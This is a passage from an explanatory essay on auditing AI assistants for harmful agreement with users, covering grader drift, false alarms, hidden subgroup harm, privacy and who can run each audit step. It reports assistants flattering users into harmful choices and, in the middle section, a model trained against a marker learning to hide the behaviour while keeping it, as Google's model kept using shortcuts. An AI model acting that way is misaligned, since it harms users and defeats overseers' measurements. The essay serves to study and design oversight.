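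A grader that has drifted will grade old conversations differently. An auditor can check for this by regrading the same 10,000 harmless conversations whenever the grader changes, and would notice if false flags rose from 20 to 40. Regrading the whole period with one grader is even safer, as Sharma and colleagues did for their year of rated conversations. The grader they used for a separate test had a different problem: it was noisy, and sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference. Random noise mostly makes real effects look smaller, whereas drift can create the appearance of a trend where none exists.

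Running many tests at once produces false alarms even if each test is sound. An auditor who tracks 20 markers in ten groups of users has 200 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm per 930 weeks on average, the auditor should expect about 11 a year. Raising the limit from 5 to 8 cuts this to roughly one every two years and, on the expected path, delays the alarm about the quarrels only from week 12 to week 14. It is a warning sign when an auditor reports one alarming result without saying how many markers they tried.

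An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of conversations come from recently bereaved people, and harmful agreement rises from 1.0% to 6.0% among them but doesn't change for anyone else. The overall rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, and detecting that would take about 163,000 conversations from each version. Detecting the rise within the group would take about 210 from each. In the Claude study, moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. Software conversations made up about 40% of use, so they would heavily influence a single average.

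The auditor has to choose the groups beforehand, because testing 20 groups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cha argues that broad groups, including the obvious choices of age and sex, hide differences among their members. Grouping users by circumstances such as bereavement may be more informative, but identifying bereaved users means inferring something private about them.

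The marker can also stop working once a company trains against it. An assistant penalized for harmful agreement might learn to add "I've only heard your side" and then take the user's side as firmly as before. The measured rate would fall while people went on losing friends, much as Google's model stopped mentioning shortcuts but kept using them. To detect this, the company should keep at least one measure out of training, such as the follow-up survey on friendships, and check whether it improves when the marker does.

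Users' ratings are a poor choice for that second measure. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average only where users had acted on the assistant's advice and later regretted it.

### Who can run each step

The conversations belong to users and are stored on the company's servers, so outsiders can do some of this work easily and some of it hardly at all.

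| Step | Who can do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Name the outcome | Anyone, preferably with users and others affected | No private data |
| Choose and check the marker | The company or outside researchers | A few hundred scripted or donated conversations |
| Keep the reference version | The company | Storage and a commitment not to retire it |
| Sample and monitor | The company, or an auditor with access | A random draw from the logs every week |
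| Link the marker to the outcome | Universities on a small scale, the company on a large one | Volunteers, ethical review and months of follow-up |
| Compare assistants | Outsiders with scripts, or a regulator with several companies' data | The same grader everywhere |
| Set the triggers | The company, with a regulator or outside auditor | A dated public document |

Outsiders can ask volunteers to donate their conversations, which lets researchers follow one person for months, whereas Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and people with the most embarrassing conversations are presumably the least likely to donate.

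Monitoring also puts users at risk, because a company that searches everyone's history for signs of loneliness or gullibility will have built a list of people who are easy to exploit. Li and colleagues want limits on what data such a system collects and how long anyone keeps it. The quarrel audit requires only a weekly count, and the company can delete the text after grading, except for the saved reference sample.

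As a compromise, an outside auditor could write the grader, the company could run it on its own servers, and the auditor would receive only the counts, with very small groups left out. The auditor would have to trust the company to run the grader properly on a random sample. As a partial check, the auditor could use ordinary accounts to hold a few thousand scripted quarrels with known grades, then give the company a list of those conversations and ask for the grader's result on each. If many are missing or have the wrong grade, the weekly counts are unreliable.
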